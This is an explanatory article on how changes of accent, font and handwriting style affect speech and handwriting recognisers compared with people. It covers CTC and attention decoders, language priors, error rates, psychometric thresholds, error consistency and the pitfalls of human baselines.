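# How changes of style affect speech and handwriting recognisers, compared with people

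## What is a sequence recogniser, and how does style reach its output?

A sequence recogniser is a computer model that turns an ordered or spatially extended input, such as a sound recording, the path of a pen or an image of a line of text, into a string of letters or words. Dictation software, automatic captions, handwriting input on phones and the tools archives use to transcribe old letters all contain one. *Handwritten Text Recognition* (Garrido-Munoz, Rios-Vila and Calvo-Zaragoza, 2025) traces how handwriting researchers adopted one method after another from speech recognition because the two problems have much the same form.

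Recognisers work best on material that resembles their training data. A new accent, a faster speaker, an unusual font or unfamiliar handwriting can cause many more errors, even where a person would hardly slow down. This gap has at least two possible explanations. Recognisers may process speech and writing differently from people, or their training data may have contained too little variety.

Four very different inputs can have the same correct output, such as the 28-character string "she left the pan by the sink". Two of the inputs are phone recordings, one of a woman from Ohio and one of a man from Auckland. His vowel in "pan" is close to hers in "pen", and the recordings also differ in pitch, pace and echo. The other two are handwritten by different people, one in round, separate letters and the other in a cramped, slanted hand whose "a" could pass for an "e".

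### Style, content and what people notice

The content of an utterance or a piece of writing is its words. Its style is everything that can change while the words stay the same, such as accent, speaking rate, font or slant. *DRA-HTR* (Pathirage, Imbert and colleagues, 2026) describes software that redraws handwritten lines in the style of another collection, and it also counts ink, paper texture and scanning conditions as style.

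This division is not marked in the signal. Roughly the same vowel difference that separates "pan" from "pen" in one person's speech is only a difference of accent between the Ohioan and the New Zealander. A recogniser therefore cannot ignore vowel quality to keep accent from affecting its output. It has to interpret each vowel in relation to the rest of what that speaker says.

Experimenters can isolate style by keeping the words the same. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) used about 26,000 recordings of speakers from across the United States reading the same prompted sentences, so any difference in errors between groups must come from the sound or the model. In machine learning, a group of speakers whom the training data did not cover is called out-of-distribution, and the mismatch between them and the training data is called a distribution shift.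 A style shift is one kind of distribution shift and a change of vocabulary is another, and the two often occur together.

When people "barely notice" a change of style, they may be unable to tell the two recordings or images apart, or they may detect the change at once but lose no accuracy. Font changes are mostly of the second kind. Any reader can see that a page has switched from a serif to a sans-serif face, yet reading speed varies only a few percent across popular fonts, according to the research that *Using Human Psychophysics to Evaluate Generalization in Scene Text Recognition Models* (Siddiqui, Sizikova and colleagues, 2020) summarises before testing two recognisers on new fonts.

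A recogniser's errors mean different things depending on whether people can detect the change that caused them. If a recogniser errs after a change that nobody can detect, its output depends on some property of the signal that people do not use. Errors on an accent that everybody can hear have a different explanation, because the difference is available to both people and the recogniser but only people compensate for it.

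### Counting errors

The usual measure of failure is the word error rate (WER). A program aligns the output with a correct transcript, finds the smallest number of edits that would turn one into the other, and divides by the length of the transcript:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / (words in the correct transcript)

The character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters. Suppose a recogniser turns "she left the pan by the sink" into "she left the pen by sink". One of the seven words is wrong and another is missing, so the WER is 2/7, or 29%. Of the 28 characters, one is wrong and four are missing ("the" and a space), so the CER is 5/28, or 18%. If the vowel had been the only mistake, the rates would have been 14% and 4%. Neither rate depends on meaning, so "pen" for "pan" counts the same as "gray" for "grey", as one word error in the WER and one character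 error in the CER. There is no limit on insertions, so a recogniser that adds enough words can score above 100%.

Evaluators usually remove differences that they do not regard as errors before they count errors. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public ranking of speech recognisers whose organisers remove punctuation and capitals, treat "zero" and "0" as the same word, and drop fillers such as "um".

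### From frames to letters

A recogniser first divides its input into frames, which are short slices of sound or narrow columns of an image, and represents each frame as a list of numbers. An encoder then turns these lists into new ones that take account of the surrounding frames, because single letters are often ambiguous. *A Novel Connectionist System for Unconstrained Handwriting Recognition* (Graves, Liwicki and colleagues) gives the example of an "n" in a handwritten "defence" that is illegible when cut out and shown alone, although the whole word is clearly legible.

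Their encoder is a recurrent neural network, which processes the frames in order and carries an internal state from each one to the next. In a plain recurrent network, the influence of an early frame shrinks or grows so fast that the network can rarely connect frames more than about ten steps apart. Long short-term memory (LSTM) solves this with gated memory cells. An input gate controls whether new input changes the cell, a forget gate controls whether the cell keeps its old value, and an output gate controls whether the rest of the network receives that value. Graves and colleagues ran one LSTM layer forward along each line and another backward, so that every frame had context on both sides. On whiteboard handwriting, the two layers together got 88.5% of characters right, compared with 81.3% for the forward layer and 85.8% for the backward layer alone.

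Before passing handwriting to the recogniser, Graves and colleagues removed as much style as they could using hand-designed steps. Their software levelled sloping lines, straightened slanted letters, scaled the writing to a standard height and width, and spaced the pen points evenly to cancel differences in writing speed. It also replaced the dots of i's and the crossbars of t's with a flag, because writers add these strokes at different moments.

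Later systems learn to do most of this in training. The network in *Unconstrained On-line Handwriting Recognition with Recurrent Neural Networks* had already done well on raw pen data. In *Fast Multi-language LSTM-based Online Handwriting Recognition*, Carbune, Gonnet and colleagues (2019) described the recogniser that Google put into service for 102 languages. It is a stack of LSTM layers with very light preprocessing. They found that large networks gave better results without hand-made features. The correction for slant or speed is now in the network's weights. It covers the slants and speeds in the training data, but may not extend to others.

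### CTC, and how a small shift flips an output

The encoder produces one result per frame, but nobody has marked which frames belong to which letter. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) gets round this by considering every possible alignment. For each frame, the network assigns a probability to every symbol and to an extra "blank" that stands for no symbol. A path picks one of these per frame. To turn a path into text, the program merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. With a dash for the blank, the path "a a – b" becomes "ab", while "a – a b" becomes "aab". The probability of a path is the product of its frame probabilities, and the probability of a string is the sum over all the paths that collapse to it:

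P(string | input) = Σ (over paths that give the string) Π (over frames t) P(symbol at t | input)

Training adjusts the network so that the correct strings receive as much probability as possible.

To see what a change of style can do, suppose that the vowel of "pan" spans two frames and that the recogniser chooses only among "a", "e" and the blank. For a familiar speaker, it gives "a" a probability of 0.50, "e" 0.40 and the blank 0.10 in each frame. A new speaker pronounces the vowel slightly differently, which moves 0.08 of the probability from "a" to "e" in each frame.

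| String | Paths | Familiar speaker (a 0.50, e 0.40, blank 0.10) | New speaker (a 0.42, e 0.48, blank 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | a a, a –, – a | 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.35 | 0.176 + 0.042 + 0.042 = 0.26 |
| "e" | e e, e –, – e | 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.24 | 0.230 + 0.048 + 0.048 = 0.33 |
| "ae" | a e | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "ea" | e a | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| (empty) | – – | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The most probable string changes from "pan" to "pen". Since the recogniser outputs only that string, a gradual change in the sound produces an abrupt change in the text. The letter stays "a" until the two probabilities meet at 0.45, and then it becomes "e". The same shift would not change the text where the margin is wide, for instance in frames that gave "a" 0.80 and "e" 0.10. An error rate measured on familiar speakers does not show how wide the margins are, which is one reason a recogniser can do very well on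 those speakers and still do badly on a new style.

Working recognisers make the same calculation on a larger scale. *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (Kingsbury, Saon and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech recogniser that produces 12.5 output frames per second, each a probability distribution over about 16,000 word fragments.

### The language prior

Some sequences of letters and words are more likely than others, and recognisers use this. By Bayes' theorem, the best transcript is the string that maximises P(input | string) × P(string). The second factor is the language prior, the probability of the string before any input arrives. Graves and colleagues add a language prior to CTC by multiplying the network's probability for a string by the probability a separate language model gives it. They acknowledge that this relies on an independence assumption that is generally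 false but reasonable as an approximation.

Suppose the prior makes "a" three times as likely as "e", as it might for "pan" and "pen" beside a sink. With the new speaker's frames, "a" now scores 0.26 × 0.75 = 0.20 and "e" scores 0.33 × 0.25 = 0.08. The recogniser correctly outputs "pan", because the prior outweighs the effect of the accent. But if somebody says "she left the pen by the sink" and the frames again come out at 0.42 for "a" and 0.48 for "e", the prior produces the wrong output, "pan", even though the sound favours "e". A somewhat clearer "e", with 0.50 against 0.40 in each frame, still loses by 0.09 to 0.18. If the blank stays at 0.10, "e" needs about 0.59 in each frame to win.

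So a prior removes some errors and adds others, and whether it helps overall depends on how well it matches the text. The gain is large when the match is good. In Graves and colleagues' whiteboard experiment, a language model built from word pairs raised word accuracy (100% minus the WER) from 74.0% to 79.7%.

In *N-gram Injection into Transformers for Dynamic Language Model Adaptation*, Meyer, Guichard and colleagues (2026) measured how well recognisers read words whose spelling patterns differ from those in their training data. They split collections of handwritten words by the letter pairs in each word, so that the test words looked much like the training words but followed different spelling patterns. On English words, TrOCR, a widely used text recogniser, had a CER of 6.7% on the familiar patterns and 21.4% on the new ones. Part of the rise may be visual, because unfamiliar letter pairs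 also look a little unfamiliar. But when the team rescored the output of their own network with letter statistics from more suitable text, its CER on the new patterns fell from 18.0% to 9.7% without any new images, so most of the extra errors seem to have come from the learned prior. Removing the prior doesn't solve the problem, since a recogniser that the team had designed to disregard letter order had a CER of 15.5% even on the familiar patterns.

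This complicates any study of style, because a new group of speakers or writers often uses new names and phrases as well as a new accent or handwriting style. An error rate alone does not separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the style.

### Attention decoders and transformers

In Google's handwriting system the prior is a separate component. One recogniser for the Arabic script serves Arabic, Persian and Urdu, each with its own language model. An attention decoder has the prior built in. It writes one symbol at a time, and each symbol depends on the ones before it as well as on the input:

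P(string | input) = Π (over positions t) P(symbol t | symbols 1 to t−1, input)

At each step, the decoder takes a weighted average of the encoded frames, using weights it has assigned that sum to one. It combines this average with the symbols already written to produce probabilities for the next symbol. Those earlier symbols come from the correct transcript during training, which is called teacher forcing, and from the decoder's own output in use. Because the decoder is trained to predict each symbol partly from the ones before it, it learns a language model from the transcripts, even if this is not intended.

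The transformer uses this kind of weighting throughout. Its encoder uses self-attention instead of a recurrent state, so the new representation of each frame is a weighted mixture of all the frames. Its decoder attends both to the encoded input and to its own earlier output. TrOCR and OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, both have this design. Many recent speech systems feed the encoded sound into a large language model (LLM) already trained on text alone. The prior then comes mostly from written language in general, and much less from transcripts of speech.

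CTC also requires the output to follow the order of the input, frame by frame. Attention decoders don't have this constraint, and *Too Good to Be True* (2026) links its absence to their ability to translate speech as well as transcribe it. Without the constraint, they can also skip a passage or write it twice.

### Which designs are in use in 2026

All of these designs are in use. On 27 March 2026 the Open ASR Leaderboard listed 86 systems. Among the open ones, counting a few hybrids twice, 32 had a transformer decoder, 26 used CTC, 12 had an LLM as decoder and 8 had a transducer, a design whose frame-by-frame output also depends on earlier symbols. A model with a transformer decoder had the lowest average WER, 5.42%. The best CTC model came 34th with 7.40%, but it ran about five times as fast. CTC has since narrowed the accuracy gap. On 4 September the IBM model that Kingsbury and colleagues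 describe was the fastest on the leaderboard, and a related model with more training data was 0.7% behind the most accurate system.

In handwriting recognition, large transformers dominate the state of the art, according to *Efficient Domain Adaptation for Text Line Recognition via Decoupled Language Models* (2026). But Pathirage and colleagues explain that LSTM networks with CTC remain widely used because transformers generally need large training sets and archives seldom have many transcribed pages. *Exploring In-Context Learning for Handwritten Text Recognition* (2026) adds that an LSTM network is enough for a single line, while paragraphs and whole pages need a transformer decoder that can select where to read next. *BullingerDB* (2026), a new handwriting dataset, includes both designs among its baselines.

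Comparisons of decoders rarely isolate the decoder's effect. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) groups fine-tuned speech models by decoder and reports the lowest median CER for CTC, at 12.0%, followed by 14.8% for attention decoders and 17.8% for LLMs, but the models also differ in their encoders and training languages. Only one pair of models shares an encoder. Both come from Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), and before fine-tuning they scored 28.5% with CTC and 27.8% with a transformer decoder, which suggests that the encoder affects accuracy more than the decoder does.

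### How one error spreads

The decoders clearly differ in what happens after a mistake. Imagine the word "black" in the cramped hand from the beginning, with an "a" that looks slightly more like an "e". The "c" is also imperfect, and the image favours it over "a" by only 3 to 2. A CTC recogniser without a language model outputs "bleck". An attention decoder also writes "ble", but its fourth letter depends on "ble" as well as on the image. English has "bleak" and "bleach", but almost no words that begin with "blec". If the decoder has learned to prefer "a" to "c" after "ble" by, say, 9 to 1, this outweighs the image and the output is "bleak". One odd letter has caused two errors, and a proofreader could easily miss them because the result is a real word.

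The two formulas show why. The probability of a CTC path is a product over frames. Once the encoder has run, the symbol chosen at one frame does not affect the probabilities at the next, a property Siddiqui and colleagues call conditional independence. In the attention formula, every factor depends on the earlier symbols, including any wrong ones.

Each CTC output still depends on the surrounding input, because the encoder mixes neighbouring frames. In one example from Graves and colleagues, a single output was sensitive to input from roughly a whole word, so a badly distorted letter can disrupt recognition of the letters around it. The encoder can also learn some regularities of the language. IBM's CTC model takes this further by feeding a middle layer's predictions back into the later layers and by including a training stage with an LLM as teacher.

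Licence plates show the problem in attention decoders unusually clearly, because the characters are legible and only their order is new. In *Relaxed syntax modeling in Transformers for future-proof license plate recognition*, Meyer, Guichard and colleagues (2025) trained TrOCR on plates that began with the letters A to F. It read 99.5% of such plates without error. On later plates, which began with G, it averaged 27.8%, and the results varied widely (±32.8). The errors were mostly in the first two characters. The decoder often replaced the initial "G" because it was improbable under the learned prior. Even when it wrote the "G" correctly, it had to predict the second character after an opening that had never occurred in training. The team attribute part of the failure to the encoder, which can also learn that certain letters do not occur near the left edge of a plate.

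Teacher forcing makes this worse because a decoder trained only on correct preceding text is not trained to continue after its own mistakes. In their handwriting experiments, Meyer and colleagues replaced earlier symbols with wrong ones during training, with a probability of 0.1. Their network's CER fell from 7.6% to 6.8% on familiar spelling patterns and from 23.4% to 18.0% on new ones.

In speech, the prior covers whole phrases, so the errors can be correspondingly large. Ginjala and colleagues report that Whisper turned an Indian-accented recording of "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" into "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". Each word of the output plausibly follows the previous ones. In another recording from the same group of speakers, a ten-word sentence about an officer named Boyd came out as "the 1st day of", repeated over and over. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic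 Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) lists unsupported repetition and the loss of long stretches of speech among the typical failures of LLM decoders too.

Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*, examined a small recogniser of this type while it was inventing words. For words that were in the recording, the deeper layers gave much of their attention to the sound. For invented words, nearly all the attention in every layer went to text. Attention weights alone do not establish a cause, but the team also switched off parts of the network in turn and found that the self-attention modules affected the invented words most. When they added a CTC component and extra attention to the audio, insertions fell from 3.69% to 0.74%, while substitutions rose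 slightly, from 4.78% to 5.20%. The recordings were all clear and of people reading aloud, so a decoder can neglect the sound even without an unfamiliar accent.

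## How is sensitivity to style measured against human perception?

A recogniser that gets 20% of the words wrong on an unfamiliar accent is not necessarily sensitive to accent. The sentences may be difficult or the microphone poor, and people might miss 15% of the words themselves. A full comparison needs four error rates, the recogniser's and people's, each in a familiar style and in the new one:

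excess sensitivity = (recogniser, new − recogniser, familiar) − (people, new − people, familiar)

In an invented example, the accent raises the recogniser's error rate from 5% to 20% and people's from 2% to 4%. The recogniser's increase is 15 percentage points and people's is 2, so the excess is 13 points. Collecting all four rates is expensive, and people often score so close to perfect in both styles that a small increase in their errors would not show. Researchers therefore also use less direct comparisons, or measure something other than the number of errors.

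### Raising a distortion until recognition fails

One way to get people away from perfect scores is to make the input harder in steps and plot accuracy against the strength of the distortion. The resulting curve is a psychometric function. For speech in noise, the strength is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the level of the speech relative to the noise in decibels (dB), and a logistic curve usually fits well:

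accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (SNR − SRT)))

The speech reception threshold (SRT) is the SNR at which a listener recognises half the words, and k sets the steepness of the curve. The numbers below are invented, with k set to 0.5 per dB for both curves and the SRT set to −7 dB for a listener and −3 dB for a recogniser.

| SNR | Listener | Recogniser | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 dB | 50% | 12% | 38 |
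| −5 dB | 73% | 27% | 46 |
| −3 dB | 88% | 50% | 38 |
| 0 dB | 97% | 82% | 15 |
| +5 dB | 99.8% | 98.2% | 1.6 |

The recogniser needs a signal-to-noise ratio 4 dB higher than people need to reach the same accuracy. At +5 dB, the two are almost equally accurate, so a test at that level alone would miss the difference. The ratio of their error rates would instead make the difference look large, because the recogniser makes about seven times as many errors at +5 dB. The difference in SRT avoids both problems because it compares the signal-to-noise ratios at which the recogniser and people reach the same accuracy.

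Experimenters can find the threshold without measuring the whole curve. In the listening tests in *Prediction of speech intelligibility with DNN-based performance measures* (2022), eight listeners each heard 20 sentences, the first at an SNR of 0 dB. The SNR of each later sentence depended on how much of the previous one the listener had understood, so it settled near the 50% point. Another 20 sentences located the 80% point, and the two points give the slope of the curve. *Thoughts on the potential to compensate a hearing loss in noise* (2021) notes that people prefer to converse closer to the 80% point, but that this point is harder to measure because the curve is shallower there. A small error in accuracy then becomes a larger error in decibels.

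Some styles can be varied by degrees, for example by speeding up a recording or slanting a line of writing. Accents and fonts have no such scale, but an accent's effect can be measured in decibels of noise by finding the SRT for each accent separately and taking the difference. *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals* (Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues, 2025) did this for languages and found that Whisper's SRT was 4.9 dB worse for German than for US English. This kind of difference is distinct from the gap between people and machines. Trinh and Mandel's *Directly comparing the listening strategies of humans and machines* cites an earlier experiment in which a recogniser needed 13 dB more than listeners on speech with varied accents and dialects. That figure includes any gap that already existed on familiar accents, so it overstates the effect of the accents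 unless the recogniser was as good as people on familiar ones.

The amount of noise a recogniser can tolerate depends on its training as well as its design. Bernd T. Meyer gave ten listeners and a standard recogniser the same noisy digit strings. To match the listeners, the recogniser needed a signal-to-noise ratio 10 dB higher with one kind of training and 21 dB higher with another.

Some performance curves have no single threshold. If short silences replace half of a recording, people do moderately badly when the gaps are long, almost perfectly when they are intermediate, worst when they are fairly short, and slightly better again when they are shortest. Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022), in *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, therefore compared the shapes of whole curves by eye. They found several close matches but interpreted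 them cautiously, because if speech carries its information at certain timescales, any system that uses that information will fail when a distortion reaches those timescales, however the system works inside. A mismatch is stronger evidence about how a system works. Weerts, Rosen and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychometrics of Automatic Speech Recognition*, found mismatches in every recogniser they tested, though fewer in the newer ones.

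### The same words in another voice, font or hand

A more direct method is to keep the words the same and change only the delivery, as Ginjala and colleagues did with their prompted sentences. Setting a printed text in two fonts takes seconds, but varying the handwriting requires either two people to copy the same text or software to redraw it.

Such matched pairs allow a finer analysis than two error rates. In an invented test of 1,000 words, a recogniser gets 870 right in both voices, 80 right only in the familiar voice, 20 right only in the new one, and 30 wrong in both. The error rate rises from 5% to 11%, even though the recogniser did better on 20 words in the new voice, perhaps because the new speaker pronounced a consonant more clearly or the first one coughed. If 80 and 20 had been 53 and 47, the result would still have differed between recordings for 100 words, but the error rate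 would have risen only from 7.7% to 8.3%.

Two real speakers with different accents also differ in voice, speed and microphone. Averaging over many speakers removes most of the effect of these other differences, unless they follow the groups being compared, as when one group mostly recorded on cheaper phones. Synthetic speech gives tighter control over them. Janak, Dozier and colleagues (2025), in *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing*, generated all 60 of their recordings with one synthetic voice, then passed them through simulated radio links with errors in bursts of one to ten bits. People were more accurate than every recogniser configuration, most clearly with long bursts, and differences between speakers can't explain this result.

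Synthesis can also separate properties that usually change together. *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?* (2026) manipulated speech rate, pitch variation and loudness, collected sarcasm ratings from people and from a model, and estimated how strongly each property affected the ratings. Loudness had the largest weight for people (0.285, against 0.061 for rate), while rate had the largest for the model (0.313, against 0.035 for loudness). The same method can be used to study word recognition, but these results don't carry over because they concern judgements of sarcasm rather than transcripts.

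Synthetic speech allows this control but is less realistic. A synthesiser can exaggerate some features of an accent and leave out others, and its clean output may be easier to recognise, or more unusual, than any real speaker's voice. Results from synthetic voices therefore need confirmation with real ones.

Even with matched pairs, near-perfect human scores can hide the effect of style. If people get 99% right in both fonts, the measured effect of the font is zero, although they may have read one font more slowly. Recording response times helps, and so does adding the same noise to both members of a pair.

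### Familiar and unfamiliar test sets

The easiest method compares a recogniser's error on a test set from the same source as its training data (in-distribution) with its error on a set from elsewhere (out-of-distribution). This requires no new recordings, but the difference in error reflects new wording and equipment as well as new style.

A shrinking gap can also mislead. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise*, Baranger and Maison (2025) trained 40 small models on one-second spoken commands, first on clean recordings and then with noise added, and also tested them on speakers from a different collection. By their robustness score, training with noise narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar speakers, but accuracy fell, and the lowest error rate any model achieved on the unfamiliar speakers rose from 2.8% to 5.4%. The score may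 also make the narrowing look more general than it was. It divides each model's old gap by its new gap and averages the results, so one model whose new gap is nearly zero can dominate the average. That would explain why the score was 30.41 for one kind of training noise and 0.90 for another.

The two accuracies also tend to rise together across models, a pattern that researchers call "accuracy on the line". Baranger and Maison observed it for clean and noisy commands. A better recogniser will therefore usually do better on a new style too, even if nothing about it deals with style in particular. Effective robustness is the part left over:

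effective robustness = out-of-distribution accuracy − the accuracy that a line fitted to other models predicts from in-distribution accuracy

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that ordinary models with 90% accuracy on familiar speakers get 70% on a new accent, and those with 95% get 80%. A recogniser that gets 95% and 80% has an effective robustness of zero, while one that gets 90% and 80% has an effective robustness of 10 points, because ordinary models with the same accuracy on familiar speakers get only 70% on the new accent. Both recognisers get 80% on the new accent, so someone choosing one for those speakers has no reason to prefer either. The difference in effective robustness matters for judging whether a training method improved generalisation or only accuracy.

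The measure depends on which models define the line. Among Baranger and Maison's weaker models, the relation stopped being linear. It almost disappeared when they used features from a large pretrained speech network, because all the models were then similarly accurate. For recognisers trained on vast web collections, it is also unclear which test sets are out-of-distribution. A steep line may only mean that the second test set is harder for everyone. Testing people on both sets adds a human point to the graph, which shows how much of the drop comes from the material.

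### Which items each one misses

Equal error rates do not imply equal abilities, since a person and a recogniser could each miss 10% of the words without missing a single word in common. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured this overlap for object recognition in photographs and drawings. They gave people and neural networks identical images, marked each answer right or wrong, and counted how often two observers were both right or both wrong. Some agreement arises by chance. For accuracies p₁ and p₂, it is

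expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and Cohen's kappa (κ) is the share of the remaining room that the observers fill:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Imagine two observers who are each 90% accurate on 100 words. By chance alone they agree on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of them. If they actually agree on 94%, κ is 0.12/0.18, or about 0.67. In counts, they are both right on 87 words and both wrong on 7, and each misses 3 that the other gets. Independent observers would share only one miss. (These numbers are invented as well.)

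Geirhos and colleagues found that people agreed with one another well beyond chance, and networks agreed with one another even more, but agreement between people and networks was close to zero in two of their experiments. *LAION-C* (2025) reports agreement with people of between 0.15 and 0.45 for more recent image models. With speech or handwriting, each word can serve as an item, but words in one sentence are not independent, because an attention decoder that makes an early mistake may miss several words in a row.

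A κ near zero is evidence against a shared strategy, but a high κ does not establish one, because different strategies can give the same result, as when two sorting programs return the same list after different steps.

Low values of κ also need careful interpretation. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that unequal accuracies limit how high κ can be. Accuracies are likely to be unequal in a study of style. If people get 98% of accented words right and a recogniser gets 80%, they can agree on at most 82% of the words, even if the recogniser misses every word that people miss. They would agree on 78.8% by chance, so κ can't exceed 0.15. A researcher might mistake that low value for evidence of different perception when it mostly reflects the difference in accuracy. Klein and colleagues propose making the task so hard that people are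 right about half the time. In their statistical model, κ then equals the proportion of responses that one observer in effect copies from the other.

Small experiments are another problem. In their simulations, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials. When they reanalysed well-known image recognition results, the general difference between people and machines held up, but many of the reported differences between networks were not statistically significant.

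### Recovering the cues from random variation

Unlike these methods, reverse correlation can identify the cues, which are the properties of the input that a listener or recogniser uses to tell one word from another. The experimenter varies a recording at random many times, collects a response to each version, and then finds which variations went with which response.

Tuttösi, Yeung and colleagues (2024), in *Mmm whatcha say?*, played listeners the sentence "I heard them say" followed by a word halfway between "pill" and "peel". A program randomly changed the pitch and speed in successive windows of a tenth of a second, and each listener judged 250 versions. As an invented example, suppose the pitch just before the word averaged 15 cents (hundredths of a semitone) above its baseline when listeners answered "peel" and 15 cents below when they answered "pill". This 30-cent difference would show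 that pitch at that moment influenced the answer, since the two averages would otherwise be about the same. In the real data, speaking rate affected the answer from up to a second before the word, and the effect changed direction shortly before the word. Listeners therefore interpret a vowel in relation to the speech around it.

When preparing their sounds, Tuttösi and colleagues found the halfway point between two words by altering the vowel in small steps until Whisper gave both words nearly equal probability. Listeners with the same boundary would choose each word about half the time. For the isolated English word, listeners chose "peel" 52% to 54% of the time. But native French speakers who heard the French equivalent, between "pull" and "poule", chose "poule" 70% of the time. A preference for the word itself may explain part of this, but Whisper's boundary is clearly not a reliable substitute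 for a French listener's.

Trinh and Mandel applied the same method to people and recognisers. They added enough noise to a sentence to make it unintelligible, then reduced the noise in randomly placed "bubbles" of time and frequency so that parts of the speech were audible. For each point in the sound, they correlated audibility with correct recognition. The listener or recogniser needs the points where this correlation is high. They found that a neural network was more like people than an older statistical recogniser was in the regions it relied on, but it missed some of the cues that people used.

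Trinh and Mandel's main test with a large vocabulary used 1,000 noisy versions of a single sentence, so the maps may not show the cues that matter in other sentences. The standard analysis also tests each point separately, so it can miss a cue that works only in combination with another, and it can't detect the effect of anything the experimenter did not vary.

### Whether people notice the change

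Experimenters have to test whether people really overlook a change that is assumed to go unnoticed. In a same-different test, people compare two recordings or images and say whether they are identical. Some people answer "different" at the slightest doubt and others only when certain, so the test must also include identical pairs for comparison. If listeners answer "different" for 30% of the altered pairs and 29% of the identical ones, they are not detecting the change.

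An ABX test avoids most of this bias. The listener hears the original (A), the altered version (B) and then X, which is one of the two, and has to say which one X is. Guessing gives 50% correct answers on average. The forced choice also reveals partial knowledge, since people who say they heard no difference may still choose correctly more often than chance.

A listener's failure on such a test is weak evidence that a change is imperceptible, especially when the test is short. In a 20-trial test, a listener needs 15 correct answers to beat chance at the usual 5% level. Someone who can detect the change slightly, and would be right 60% of the time in the long run, scores below 15 about seven times in eight. Showing convincingly that a change is imperceptible takes many more trials, or a confidence interval that rules out any detection rate large enough to matter.

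The instructions given to participants also affect what they notice. People comparing two versions side by side can find differences that they would never notice when listening to one recording for its meaning. A side-by-side test therefore measures what people can detect rather than what they notice in ordinary use. Neither predicts recognition accuracy. The distortions that Adolfi and colleagues used sounded unnatural even to untrained listeners, who still understood much of the speech.

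### Human baselines

Whatever the method, the result depends on which people take part. *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* compares recognisers with three groups of listeners on Arabic speech. At a signal-to-noise ratio of −10 dB, blind listeners got 85% right, sighted listeners 60% and hearing-impaired listeners 25%. A recogniser that got 55% right would be 30 points worse than the blind listeners but 30 points better than the hearing-impaired listeners.

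In a study of accent, the listeners' own dialect matters most. A listener from Auckland has no trouble with an Auckland "pan" but may find an Ohioan's harder. Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, recruited only native speakers of British English, so their human baseline is clear but specific to those listeners. Researchers who recruit online have less control over who is listening. Cooke, Barker and colleagues (2011), in *Crowdsourcing for word recognition in noise*, name listeners' language background and sound quality as the main obstacles to crowdsourced listening tests. In *Comparison of remote experiments using crowdsourcing and laboratory experiments on speech intelligibility* (2021), remote listeners scored lower than laboratory listeners and varied more. Using their lower scores as the human baseline makes a recogniser look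 better than it is.

People and recognisers also have to be given the same task. The 20 listeners in *Too Good to Be True* could pause and replay recordings, which averaged 11 seconds and contained several sentences. Janak and colleagues let listeners hear each recording only once. Replays give people extra chances to make out a difficult word, but without them a long recording also tests people's memory, a difficulty recognisers don't have. Trinh and Mandel's human listeners picked the sentence from a list, while the recognisers had to transcribe it freely, so a person could succeed by making out only one or two words.

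People use the rest of a sentence to guess an unclear word, and recognisers use a language prior, but context doesn't help both equally. Janak and colleagues removed most of this help by using random licence plates, spelled out in the radio alphabet. Listeners who know that alphabet will still turn a garbled "novembo" into "November", so the researchers added a program that matched each word in the recogniser's output to the most similar word in the alphabet. The recogniser's score therefore depends partly on how good that program is.

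Recognisers are scored against transcripts made by people, who don't always agree on what was said. On American religious radio, a recogniser had a WER of 5.14% against human transcripts, but two people who transcribed the same clips differed by 2.57%, according to *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026). Classroom speech is harder to transcribe. For the main reference transcripts in *Beyond Aggregate WER* (2026), a study of online Spanish lessons, people corrected the output of the video-call software Zoom. In a sample of under six minutes, these transcripts agreed with ones made from scratch on only 92% of the words. Two recognisers scored against the same imperfect reference can still be ranked with some confidence, but an error rate of a few percent against that reference means little by itself.

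Normalisation, the removal of differences that do not count as errors, can also shift results. In *A Unified and Reproducible Experimentation Framework for Speech Understanding*, Peng, Du and colleagues (2026) express a recogniser's performance as the best known error rate divided by its own. When they rescored one system on a standard test set with their own normalisation, this ratio differed by about 0.3 from the one implied by its developers' published figure. When error rates are low, a small change is enough to cause such a shift. If the best rate is 1.5%, a change from 1.9% to 3.0% lowers the ratio from 0.79 to 0.50. Human transcripts need at least as much care, because people also make typing mistakes and may write "gonna" where the reference has "going to".

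Human baselines borrowed from earlier studies have all these problems. Adolfi and colleagues took their human curves from publications dating back as far as 1950, which used different sentences, listeners and scoring rules. This is reasonable for comparing the general shape of two curves, but it could not support a claim that a recogniser needs, say, 3 dB more than people do.

### What the word error rate leaves out

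All the methods that count errors share the weaknesses of counting, such as giving a serious error the same weight as a trivial one. *SITAR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "depart at fifteen" transcribed as "depart at fifty". The WER counts this as a single substitution, though it could make someone miss a train.

In *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, Zhong and Bezzam (2026) announced a test of how well speech recognisers preserve details such as phone numbers, file paths and commands. Its 300 recordings of workplace speech contain 1,482 marked values of this kind. Although Whisper and a recogniser from NVIDIA both had a WER near 10%, Whisper preserved 87.3% of the values and the NVIDIA model 78.8%.

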